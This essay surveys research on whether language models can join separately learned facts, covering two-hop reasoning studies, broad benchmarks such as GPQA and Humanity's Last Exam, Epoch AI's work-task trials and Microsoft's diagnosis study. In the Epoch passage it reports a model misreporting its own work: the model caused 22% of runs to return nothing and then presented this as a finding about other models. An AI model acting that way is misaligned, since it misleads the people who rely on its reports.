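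The argument doesn't fully match the result. The 80,000 examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, so an ideal learner would have switched to the double lookup and answered nearly everything, unless the double lookup has a fixed overhead of more than 25,500 entries. The actual model improved gradually and stopped at 34%. If it does prefer simple solutions, that preference must work differently from the one the argument assumes.

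The researchers also couldn't keep adding examples, because there are only so many two-hop facts within the experts' own areas. Instead, they varied the wording, using several templates and encyclopedia-style entries written by GPT-4o-mini. Rewording the single facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, but rewording the two-hop examples had no effect. Larger models did only slightly better in preliminary tests.

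Longer chains are harder still. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The models could learn to answer without writing out any steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with chain length. Longer chains also required more layers, the successive stages of processing in the network. Introducing the training material in a planned order reduced the data requirement but did not eliminate it.

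The networks' architecture may be part of the problem. To answer a two-hop question in a single pass, a model has to identify the linking name in its lower layers, then use it to retrieve the other fact in its upper layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the upper layers of standard models do this unreliably with facts that never appeared in a two-hop example during training. Having the network run through the same layers repeatedly improved accuracy on such facts, but it remained imperfect.

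*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) keeps the standard design and changes the mix of training text. In its main experiments, the fictional world has 200 entities, and 5% of the facts appear only on their own, never in a two-hop example. The researchers report some success in getting models to combine these isolated facts. Their test is stricter than the one by Abreu and colleagues, in which a fact could appear in two-hop examples within its own area. The isolated facts may also be more like a narrow specialist's finding that nobody has yet used in a wider argument.

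### Writing down the middle step

The largest improvement came from chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Abreu and colleagues trained the model on two-hop questions whose answers named the linking entity and then gave the final answer. In the test, the model had to produce both, but only the final answer counted, and accuracy rose to 62%.

Abreu and colleagues remark that writing out the middle step reduces generalisation to selection. In the example, the model first has to state where Glimmerhold died, which one expert has already written down. Once "Galadron Abyss" is on the page, the model only has to state who governs it, which another expert has written down. The model can follow a different expert at each step, so it never has to join the two facts in a single pass.

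No expert could have given the complete answer, so this is still synthesis. The routed ceiling still limits each step, because the model does no better on either step than the expert it follows, but it no longer limits the whole question. The written name works like a message from one expert to the other, like those the observers on Cunningham's farm could exchange.

The model got more than a third of the questions wrong even when it could take the facts one at a time, though it knew the single facts almost perfectly. Abreu and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps it had learned the facts as plain statements and found them harder to recall in a question-and-answer format. The 62% is probably not a fixed limit. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes earlier work on another synthetic set of facts, in which training with written-out steps brought accuracy to nearly 100%, even for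 facts that had never appeared in a combination.

### Where the fictional world is too simple

Each two-hop question, such as "who governs the place where Glimmerhold died", specifies which facts to look for and in what order. A person trying to connect two fields usually has no such plan, and must first notice that a fact in one field bears on a problem in the other. The experiment does not measure this search, which could be much harder than combining the facts.

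The experts also all use the same name for the same thing, such as Galadron Abyss, so the link between two areas is easy to recognise. Real specialists may use different terms for the same thing, or the same term for different things. The tests with varied phrasing changed the sentences around the names but not the names themselves.

The generalisation test also leaves out false beliefs, unlike the other two tests. A model that learns from real text has to deal with mistakes and divided knowledge at once, and errors build up when it combines facts, as they did on the farm.

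The models were small, and they had trained on a great deal of human writing before they were trained on the simulated experts' writing. The invented names ensured that the facts were new to the models, but the models may already have had some general ability to combine facts. The experiments therefore control the experts' knowledge more tightly than the source of the models' skills.

Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery". Every correct answer in their fictional world follows from facts that the experts had written down. The test could not include a question that required a new observation or a method that none of the experts used.

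## Large models asked to join two facts learned apart

A network can store two facts without storing what follows from them. The model that imitated simulated experts connected such facts on only about a third of the questions when it could not write out the middle step. But that model was small, and its facts were new to it. Researchers have tested much larger models in the same way, first with real facts and later with invented ones.

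### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked the GPT-3 family of models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often knew both facts and still got the combined question wrong. The researchers called this the "compositionality gap":

gap = 1 − (combined questions answered correctly) / (questions whose separate facts the model knows)

The numerator counts only questions that are also in the denominator. If a model can state both facts for 80 questions but answers only 48 of the combined questions correctly, it misses 32 of the 80, a gap of 40%.

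Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again on newer models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). In one of their tasks, the model gets a book's title and must give the year its author was born. In another, it gets a word and must give its opposite in Spanish. Across four such tasks, the gap in Meta's Llama 3 models fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons in writing before it answers. A similar pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek differed less, at 41% and 31%.

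A model can give the right answer without joining two facts. Many web pages mention both the song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the two without retrieving John Lennon. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, therefore looked inside Llama 2 models as they completed prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". When the researchers changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition", the internal signal for Stevie Wonder grew stronger about 70% of the time. When they strengthened that signal artificially, the model's answer moved closer in 60% of cases to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder directly. Both effects appeared together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information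 to find the singer's mother.

Results varied widely between types of question. For up to 23% of the types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text. The best models still joined the facts 80% of the time when the middle item was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

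### Two invented facts

When a test uses real facts, nobody can be sure what the training text contained. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned (trained further) four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on text describing 693 invented trios, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. An earlier version of the paper called the failure they found the "two-hop curse", and the name is still used.

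For 450 of the trios, the training text included both facts and the combined question, answered with and without the middle step, to teach the models how to join facts. For the other 243, the text included only the two separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked the models the combined question about those 243, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure the penalty, it was about the same for the correct city as for a city picked at random from the other test answers.

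These models did worse than the model that imitated the simulated experts, although they were larger. One likely reason is that the facts in their test questions had never appeared in any combined example, whereas many of the simulated experts' facts had. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, appearing in a combined example matters mainly for the fact the model must look up second.

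Balesni and colleagues' next test fits that pattern. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about real things, such as that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for the creator or release year of her favourite language, which the model had to know from its original training. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any steps. When the question named the real item directly, it answered only about 65%, so it managed roughly three in ten of the questions it knew enough to answer. A model can therefore combine an invented fact with a well-known one without writing out steps, but not reliably. The contrast with the results for two invented facts surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

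The model also scored above chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The shared-document result is weaker evidence of joining than it looks, because if "Russ" and "Showing" keep appearing together, the model can learn to associate them directly and ignore Hay. Whoever wrote the document has also done part of the joining by putting the two facts together. When the researchers placed facts about ten other trios between the two relevant facts, accuracy fell to chance.

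### Too late, or in the wrong form

The leading explanation for these failures is that the network retrieves the first fact too late to look up the second. These models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed series of layers, and within a single pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a network has to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If it identifies Lennon only in layer 20, but the fact about his spouse is stored in layer 10, it can't retrieve that fact in the same pass.

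Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found signs of this sequence in six models. They could usually read the middle item from early layers, at the word "Imagine", and the final answer from later layers, at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the middle item first became readable around layer 9 in questions the model answered correctly and around layer 12 in those it got wrong. Of the other five models, three also showed a delay on questions they got wrong, though one delay was tiny, and two showed none.

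The researchers then copied the network's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue. This gave the model a second chance to look up the fact, and corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. The measure is generous, because it counts a failure as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer network has 496 pairs. The result suggests that the network often contained the missing fact, but the method does not give the model a way to find the right pair.

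Lateness does not seem to be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the right order by training those about spouses into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and those about birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. They also point out that if facts were scattered evenly through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should have been around 50% even without this change.

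They suspect a mismatch between the middle item's two roles. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input, and the network may represent the two differently. Writing the name down removes the mismatch, because the model then reads "Hay" like any other word, starting from the lowest layer.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) strongly supports this idea. Shi edited facts in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for instance by giving a person a new nationality. An edited model can name the person's new country but still answer a question about the head of state of that person's country as if nothing had changed. Shi replaced the model's internal representation of the phrase that stood for the country with the one it forms when it reads the new country's name in a plain sentence. In Qwen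 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, slightly above the 51% that the unedited model scored on its original facts. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

In unedited models, inserting the right representation helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. The middle item apparently has to arrive early enough and in a form that the next lookup can use. This may be why correcting the order of the layers had no effect by itself.

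Shi then changed the training so that a new fact would produce the right representation from the beginning. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on half-invented questions like those Balesni and colleagues devised. The maximum was 67%, the model's accuracy when the question named the real item. The method needs each new fact set out as a subject, a relation and an object, which ordinary text does not provide. The model must also already have a good representation of the middle item, as it does for Japan but not for an invented person like Hay.

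Models also do not always take two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a clear trace of the middle word when Llama 3 3B turned a word into its Spanish opposite. They found no trace of the director when the same model went from a film to its director's birth year, even when it answered correctly. The model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou attribute many failures to a different stage, where the model extracts the property the question asks for. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps follow the order of the layers.

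### Working out a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* seems to contradict the two-hop curse, because its models identified a hidden city from scattered documents without writing any reasoning. The researchers gave five cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed much about the labelled city's location.

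When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities and ten training runs. The researchers also asked which food people commonly eat there, offering alternatives from neighbouring countries, and the models gave the right food an average probability of 57%. To answer, a model has to combine the location it inferred with something it already knew about the local food, much as Llama combined Nadia's favourite language with that language's creator.

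The difference from Russ and Hay probably comes from what the training rewards. Each labelled city appeared in about 5,000 statements, and a network can better predict all those about City 50337 if it places the city in Paris. Storing the birthplace of Russ's spouse would not help a network predict either of the separate facts about Russ and Hay. Imitation training can therefore lead a network to join scattered evidence unprompted, but it rewards this only when the result helps predict the text.

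Joining the facts during training also seems to matter. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason in writing, it essentially failed to work out the cities.

The successes had limits. The models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average for faraway cities, and were worse for cities closer than those in the training text. In the experiments with hidden arithmetic functions, models did poorly at defining the more complicated functions. When they had to apply one newly learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though they had been trained on combinations of other functions. This test most resembles the one with Russ and Hay, because both parts were new, and the result was almost as poor.

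A rare connection between two specialist fields would not come with 5,000 statements pointing to it. The city task therefore shows that a model can join facts unprompted, but under unusually favourable conditions.

### What newer models can do without writing

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 leading models on two-hop questions about real facts. Many of the models scored zero in most categories unless they could write out their steps. More recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from real facts that are unlikely to appear together. To answer one, a model must add the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900 and give the day of the month on which that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on 7 November, so the answer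 is 7. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the network does some computation at each one and can use the results later. Since information moves only upwards through the layers, filler allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Writing down "Camus" does add steps, because the model can then start again from the lowest layer with the name as input.

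On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Google does not let users turn off the Gemini model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt suppressed it by starting the answer for the model and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt sees a small chance that some hidden reasoning got through and inflated Gemini's scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 chained facts together much more easily when it didn't have to recall them. Greenblatt gave it tables containing all the possible facts for each step and repeated the question and tables several times. It then answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, still without writing out any steps. Looking up an entry in a table is mostly text matching, so the test leaves out what seems to be the hardest part of the task, retrieving one fact from memory and using it to retrieve another.

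Models also recall several facts side by side more easily than in a chain. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two test questions. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asked which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did. Most of the difference in accuracy between the two questions came from the extra lookup at the end, which has to wait for the sum.

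The improvement extends beyond trivia. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks and rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Without written reasoning, leading models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

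### Which of the older findings still hold

Yang and colleagues found that larger models were no better at the later step, but they studied only three sizes of Llama 2. This does not look like a general limit, because accuracy on two-hop questions has risen from about 10% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. But researchers know little about how these commercial models were built, so better training may explain the gain as much as size does. Some of that training was reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

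Two findings have held up better, that writing out the steps helps and that longer chains are harder. Newly taught facts also remain harder to use than familiar ones. In Shi's tests, Qwen 2.5 14B with ordinary fine-tuning correctly answered 38% of questions that relied on an edited fact, compared with 61% of the original versions. That model is far smaller than the leading ones, and the largest model Balesni and colleagues tested on two invented facts was GPT-4o, so today's best models might do better on both tests.

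For a model that has read many specialists, the facts most worth joining may be the hardest to join without writing out its steps. Greenblatt's questions use elements, Nobel laureates and American states, which appear in a great many documents, while a specialist's finding may appear in only a few. If someone asks the right question and lets the model write out its steps, it needs only to know each fact separately. Otherwise, the network has to connect the facts in a single pass or must already have connected them during training. In all these tests except the city and function experiments, the model was also told which facts to connect, so it did not have to find them.

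## Examinations in every academic subject

Broad examinations are the clearest example of breadth without synthesis. They cover dozens of subjects, but most questions belong to only one, so a model rarely has to combine fields. The answer keys limit these tests further, because if one person could write the answer to a question, that person already had all the knowledge it requires.

### An expert score that no expert achieved

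*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the examination known as MMLU. MMLU has 57 parts, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 four-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination.

The researchers estimated that experts would get 89.8% right, though nobody sat the whole examination. For parts taken from real examinations, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for medical licensing, and they made an educated guess where they had no such score. Because the estimate assumes a different strong candidate in each subject, it is a rough version of the routed ceiling. It is probably somewhat below that ceiling, because the best candidate in a subject scores above the 95th percentile.

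People without special training, recruited through the online job site Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. A hypothetical specialist who scored 89.8% in one subject and 34.5% in each of the other 56 would average 35.5% if all subjects counted equally. GPT-3, a 2020 base model trained only by imitation, averaged 43.9%, which is higher than that specialist's average, but it scored below the estimated expert level in every subject. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing would give.

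However, a specialist who averaged 43% outside their own subject would have erased GPT-3's lead. Many graduates could probably do that, because some parts of MMLU are at high-school level.

UnifiedQA, a much smaller model than GPT-3, scored 48.9% after further training on other sets of questions and answers. This training was still imitation, since the model learned to reproduce written answers. By 2025 the leading models had passed 90%, but the estimate of the experts' score rests partly on guesses, so a lead of a point or so over them means little.

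### Specialists at home and abroad

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023, with measured human scores in place of guesses. According to Steel.dev's benchmark catalogue, experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, which were meant to be too hard for a clever outsider to answer by searching the web. People with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they could identify afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access. These outsiders were PhD candidates themselves, according to *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, a post in the newsletter From the New World.

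Random guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Scientific training and a search engine helped very little outside a person's own field.

These figures make it possible to estimate what one specialist would average across the three sciences. With equal numbers of questions from each, the average is:

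(65% + 34% + 34%) / 3 ≈ 44%

A model that only matched each specialist in the specialist's own science would score 65%, about 21 points above a single specialist's average across all the sciences, without knowing more about any science than its specialists. Using the more generous 74% for specialists raises the single specialist's average to 47% and widens the lead to 27 points. If a share w of the questions came from the specialist's own science, the specialist's average, using the 65% figure, would be 34 + 31w percent, so a physicist would average only 49.5% on a test that was half physics.

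### Whether models now beat specialists in their own fields

*FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test appeared. That was better than the outsiders but worse than the calculated average for one specialist. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

| Who or what answered | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Outsiders with web access | 34% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 39% |
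| One specialist across three sciences (calculated) | 44% |
| Specialists in their own science | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 95% |

The last score comes from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), which uses a subset of 198 questions chosen for difficulty and quality. On 1 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 were within a point of the leader. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer distinguishes their performance. According to the catalogue LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the highest attainable score is about 95%, because some questions are invalid.

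Specialists also score higher on this subset than on the full set, though the reported figures differ. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page of evaluation code and results, gives 69.7%, while LabIndex gives 81.3%. The selection of questions may explain part of the increase, if questions that experts agreed on were more likely to be included. The leading models score well above even the higher figure.

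A high overall score could still hide weakness in one science. A score of 95.45% means nine wrong answers out of 198. If each science supplied 66 questions and all nine mistakes were in one science, the model would still score 86% there. In a science with only 20 questions, the same nine mistakes would lower its score to 55%. On the whole test, though, models now clearly outscore the typical specialist working in their own field, which is a stronger result than breadth alone would produce.

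Models have not exceeded the person best equipped to answer each question, presumably its author, because a model can at most match the answer key.

The models that score above 90% have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can't be credited with the result. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is a clearer measure of what text prediction achieved by itself. But later base models are larger and were trained on more text, so GPT-3's score is a poor guide to how much of the current scores imitation could account for.

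Outside these sciences, the comparison with specialists is harder. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports GPT-5.4's scores on four-choice questions in eight named research areas, which range from 77% in medicine to 90% in environmental science. That 13-point spread is much smaller than the 31-point drop in GPQA specialists' scores when they answered questions outside their own fields, although the questions are different.

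### An examination built from the models' failures

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious test of breadth. Its 2,500 questions, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, cover more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet, marine biology and Biblical Hebrew. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds.

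Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* first tried each question on leading models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who chose the final set. This filtering partly explains the low early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. Claude Fable 5 later led Artificial Analysis' results on the exam with 55.5%, a score that predates Fable 5.2.

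No single person could come close to that. If the examination had a hundred equal subjects, a specialist who answered everything in one and nothing in the others would score 1%. A mathematician would do better, because the examination emphasises mathematics, but even the best individual score would be very low.

Whether models beat the specialists in each subject is unknown, because Phan and colleagues report no score for people sitting the examination. *ReThinker* (2026) says human experts score above 90% but describes no measurement. A score that high would be surprising, because Phan and colleagues estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions or answers, and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

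Such errors can make a test understate models' knowledge. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions in their own subfields. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 202 questions to 116, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score on it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The higher percentage comes from removing questions, since the average number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 95 to about 91. The physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so faulty questions it had happened to get right could stay in.

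Their results on another test are harder to explain that way. The physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and dropped only one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. These results suggest the original scores understated the models' knowledge of physics, although no physicist's score on the corrected questions is available for comparison.

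### Leaked questions and lucky options

High scores might also overstate what a model knows. If a question and its answer were in the training text, the model could have memorised the answer. MMLU is especially vulnerable to this because all its questions came from free sources. Phan and colleagues published their 2,500 questions but kept a separate private set to detect models that had merely memorised the public answers.

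The corrected scores from Ansari and colleagues are consistent with some leakage of test material into training data. Three leading models scored 85% to 95% on physics tests drawn from public material and 55% to 87.5% on tests that experts wrote from scratch. The newer, expert-written tests are also harder, which could explain the gap.

The strongest evidence against memorisation comes from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept. The model can't have copied a published answer key, though its training text may well have included the underlying physics. That doesn't undermine a claim of breadth, because human specialists also learned most of their physics by reading.

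Multiple-choice questions are easier because test-takers can guess or rule out implausible options. Guessing contributes much of an outsider's 34% on GPQA but little of a model's 95%, which would still be about 94% after correcting for guessing. The specialists had the same four options. In Humanity's Last Exam, only 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact answer.

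From the New World objects that people mislabel GPQA as a test of reasoning, when it shows retrieval beyond what search engines offer. This objection matters less for breadth than for claims about intelligence, because breadth consists of retrieving specialist knowledge in many fields.

### Knowledge that examinations leave out

Examinations test only part of what specialists know. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam gave a score of zero to questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, because a program could not grade the answers reliably. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so they test knowledge that is hard to find in print. But a researcher also has to decide which experiment is worth doing and notice when it has gone wrong. Humanity's Last Exam says that high accuracy on its questions would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

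Epoch AI tested this directly by giving models work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The first round had six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standard for employees, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

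The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for other models so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Both models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which more closely resemble examination questions.

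*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models tested in a November round met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Leading the index evidently doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

Models also fall short on other professional tests. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, where models must study a client's records and prepare tax work, the best model met 95% of the grading criteria in only 10.8% of attempts. Surge AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, gives no score for tax accountants. Models' performance also varies by profession. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields, from chip design to law, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but consider it bad at software engineering.

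Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks diverge from work partly because test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models towards the tests. The gap is narrowing in places. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its first round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

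A model could fail to meet the employee standard on every task and still have unusual breadth. The standard compares the model with the right employee for each task, so it resembles the routed ceiling. A designer might also fail at planning an experiment. The first round had five categories of tasks, and an employee who fully met the standard in one would have to average about 56% in the other four to equal the leaders' 65%. Some of Epoch's staff could perhaps do that, since people who work together pick up parts of each other's jobs, but the test did not measure whether they can.

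## Medical diagnosis across specialties

A patient with weak legs, easy bruising and bleeding gums could go to a neurologist, a haematologist or a dentist, and the right diagnosis may depend on someone noticing that the symptoms share a cause. Diagnosis is therefore a better test of combining knowledge across specialties than broad examinations, where most questions stay within one subject. Doctors work both alone and in groups, so researchers could in principle compare a model with either.

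### One finding at a time

Most tests of diagnosis give the model a summary that already contains every relevant finding. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI, 2025) made the model ask for the findings instead. The test used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

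Each test begins with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil, which antibiotics have not relieved. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what they specifically request. If they order a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that ordering the test was a mistake. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies found none that gave away the diagnosis.

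Another model grades the final answer out of five. A four or five counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The researchers' own doctors graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with the model on five of them. The researchers added up the cost of each investigation, counting $300 per visit plus the price of each test ordered, taken from a US health system's price list.

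Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five members of a panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth pushes for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

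The five panel members are all the same model, not a cardiologist, a neurologist and other specialists, so none has information that the others lack. The panel therefore imitates the way a team argues but does not combine different people's knowledge.

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models attempted all 304.

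| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. Adding a single panel to OpenAI's o3 cut the cost by 40% but raised its score by about three points, which was not statistically significant. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

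Memorised cases are unlikely to explain the scores. Most of the 56 recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the older ones. As with the top examination scores, though, reinforcement learning may account for some of o3's success.

### The generalist's range and the specialist's depth

Nori and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that medicine is too large for any doctor to master. A doctor can learn a little about most of it or a great deal about one part, so hospitals have generalists refer patients to specialists. The researchers argue that a language model can combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. Microsoft said in its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2025), that in many respects the system's clinical reasoning exceeded that of "any individual physician".

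The study supports the claim about range better than the claim about depth. The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right, so even GPT-4o did better than every doctor in the group. But no specialists took part, so the study could not show whether they would have beaten the models in their own fields. A haematologist might well have beaten MAI-DxO on the blood disorders.

We also can't tell from the published averages how well these generalists would have done if someone had picked the best answer to each case. About 14 doctors attempted each case. If every doctor had an independent 20% chance of being right on every case, at least one would have been right about 95% of the time, which is higher than MAI-DxO's accuracy. If a few easy cases accounted for most of the correct answers, the figure would be far lower.

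The more common objection is that the doctors worked under unrealistic conditions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they had no access to colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. Few doctors would handle a baffling patient that way, so the test showed that the AI beat individual doctors working alone from memory.

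Nori and colleagues accept much of this. They banned searching because doctors could have found the answers to the cases online, and chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields. They acknowledge that real generalists would refer many of these patients to specialists, and leave open whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a hospital team.

### When the doctors could look things up

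A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed part of the objection. MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal's cases right, while generalists who could consult reference materials got 36%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Without references, the doctors got 22%, according to 박정민's Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Textbooks and the internet therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap. The system also outscored the doctors, 80% to 47%, on cases from a database of American emergency admissions. These cases are closer to ordinary hospital work, and the doctors did better on them than on the journal's cases.

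Even with references, the doctors were generalists working alone. References do not turn a generalist into a specialist, just as web access did little to help people answer GPQA science questions outside their field.

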